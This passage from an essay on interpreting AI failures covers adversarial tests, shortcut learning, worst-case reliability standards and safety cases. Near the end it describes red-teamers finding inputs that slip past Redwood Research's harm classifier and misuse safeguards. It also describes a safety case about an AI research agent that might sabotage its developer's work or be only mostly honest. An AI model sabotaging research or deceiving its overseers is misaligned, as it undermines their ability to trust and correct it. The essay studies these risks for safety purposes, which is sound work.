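Neither result shows that people and networks see in the same way, since agreement can be above chance but far from complete, and people usually get more than a glimpse. But people may also look more robust than they are, because nobody can copy a person's brain and run millions of trial inputs through it, so attacks on people have to be indirect, like the altered cat. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against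 an inflated picture of human ability. Comparing machines with real people, like the human raters on Humanity's First Exam, avoids this.

Even careful comparisons can become outdated. Firestone's example of a real deficit is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine networks scored at or near chance on this task, and none of the obvious handicaps explained their failure. The next year, Christina Funke and colleagues reported that a larger network of the same general type could learn such tasks well. The nine networks' failure was real, but it did not show what this type of network could learn.

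For language models, a failure is better evidence of a missing ability if it persists when testers change the wording, allow more room for the answer and use new examples of the same problem. Looking inside the model can also help show whether the ability is missing. Venkatesh's small models contained the right count of a repeated word but gave the wrong one, so they had part of the ability being tested. This matters to a researcher trying to repair the model, but not to a user who needed the right count.

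### Understating what AI can do

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often use failures to make AI look weaker than it is. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test, and the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, but researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

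Published analyses of language models commonly lagged behind the newest models. Bowman looked at ten such papers from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%. Someone who read the latest reports of success alongside the latest studies of failure would have been reading about different generations of models.

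Bowman especially criticizes conclusions drawn from tests made of questions that a model got wrong, and points out that someone could build such a test against people too. Many disagreements about language are matters of judgement, so a careful person will sometimes differ from the majority. A test made only of the questions where that happens would give that person 0%. Researchers have nevertheless used scores on Adversarial NLI, whose writers looked for examples that models would get wrong, to claim that language models ignore negation.

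Coverage of Humanity's Last Exam has encouraged a similar mistake. Kevin Roose explained in a January 2025 *New York Times* article that the organisers had screened the questions against leading models, but the headline, "When A.I. Passes This Test, Look Out", presents the exam as a gauge of how powerful AI has become. Later models have scored higher, but even those scores do not show how well the models would do as doctors or researchers, or on ordinary exams.

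Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a model like it. Anyone reporting the exam's first results would then state that the models included GPT-4o and o1, that much better models now exist, and that the organisers had kept questions because these models failed them.

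Bowman doesn't ask for the same statement about successes, because developers try to preserve successes and remove failures in the next generation of models. This is a reasonable general rule, but some failures last. KataGo, for example, remained vulnerable to the ring strategy after retraining. Finding out whether an old failure still applies requires a test, which often takes only a few minutes for a public model.

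Understatement also does practical harm. A company that finds a model useful has little reason to listen to researchers who say the model understands nothing, even when they are right that it discriminates against some job applicants. Bowman also argues that society will prepare badly for the effects of more capable systems if experts deny that AI is improving. Bowman still considers hype a real and harmful problem.

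### Failures that expose a shortcut

A surprising failure sometimes justifies a lower opinion of a model, because it shows that a high score came from something other than the ability the test was meant to measure. Bowman credits several studies of such failures with correcting inflated claims.

A 2019 paper by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test in which a model reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses which of two assumptions connects them. BERT answered up to 77% of the questions correctly, only three percentage points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that certain words, such as "not", were more common in the correct options, and that these cues accounted for BERT's whole result. When they added a version of each question with the claim negated and the correct option switched, so that the cues pointed equally to right and wrong answers, every model they tested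 fell to chance accuracy.

Niven and Kao altered the whole test to remove a particular cue, without selecting questions by whether BERT got them wrong. BERT's fall to chance is therefore much stronger evidence that its original 77% score depended on the cue than a low score on questions it had already failed would be. The result was limited to that test and models from 2019, and didn't show that no language model could follow an argument.

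Firestone describes a case in which changing the training removed a shortcut. Many image classifiers labelled a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. They relied on texture because it was enough to do well in their training. Researchers then trained networks on pictures with swapped textures, so that only shape identified the animals, and these networks classified such pictures by shape.

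### When a single failure could be a disaster

The danger from a failure depends on its consequences as well as its frequency. A wrong move in Go harms nobody, however reliably someone can provoke it. A system that makes a $10 mistake once in 100 uses costs an average of 10 cents per use. A system that makes a $1 billion mistake once in a million uses fails far less often but costs an average of $1,000 per use.

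Averages help even less when a mistake is irreversible. In essays from 2018 and 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system that could quickly do permanent damage. Such a system must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs. It could meet this standard while making many small mistakes, as long as none was catastrophic.

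Christiano later described a situation as *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters very much. Developers can then watch for errors and retrain the system before the damage adds up. This doesn't work if the first error is disastrous, or if an opponent is looking for such an error.

In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to reach very high reliability on a harmless substitute for a catastrophe. They used a language model to continue stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. On ordinary inputs, the classifier reduced the share of such continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003%. They then paid people to find examples that got past the classifier and trained it on those examples. After this training, people using a software tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new example, up from 13.

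Someone could therefore find a failure in under half an hour even though the average failure rate was one in 33,000. The extra training made attacks slower but did not measurably reduce the failure rate on ordinary inputs, and Redwood later said the project had fallen well short of its original aim. The models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current filters.

### Standards that a system could meet

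Nobody knows how to show that a useful AI system meets a standard that forbids failure on any input, unless the system is simple or very limited. Complete verifiers cannot handle large language models, and for most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody can write an exact rule for which answers are acceptable. Critics of unrestricted worst-case standards therefore want developers to state which inputs a reliability claim covers, what counts as a failure and how often failures may occur.

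*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) takes this position, while *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) stresses the need to bound the worst outcomes. The two are compatible, because a bound on the probability and size of a disaster is weaker than a guarantee that no input causes an error. They differ more over what to do when nobody can establish the bound. Someone worried about irreversible harm will want to delay using the system, while someone who thinks the harm is limited may accept a measured failure rate.

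Recent *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) tend to combine the two approaches. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They argue only that training would make the agent *mostly* honest, and add a separate premise that the agent's work can tolerate some errors. If one false result could cause a disaster, that premise would be false and the safety case would fail.

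*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, deals with people who want an AI assistant to help them do harm. It accepts that some of them may get past the safeguards. Testers estimate how much effort this takes, and the developer uses the estimate to calculate how many people the safeguards would deter. One successful attack therefore doesn't refute the safety case, though it might if it revealed an easy method that anyone could copy.

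Limits outside the model can sometimes provide a worst-case guarantee that the model itself cannot. Suppose a company lets an AI agent approve refunds, and separate software caps them at $50 each and 1,000 a day. If that software works, the company can lose at most $50,000 a day through the agent's refunds, no matter what customers type or how often the agent is wrong. But this requires someone to identify the harmful action in advance and control it. For example, once a model has given someone working instructions for a weapon, limiting the model can't take them back.
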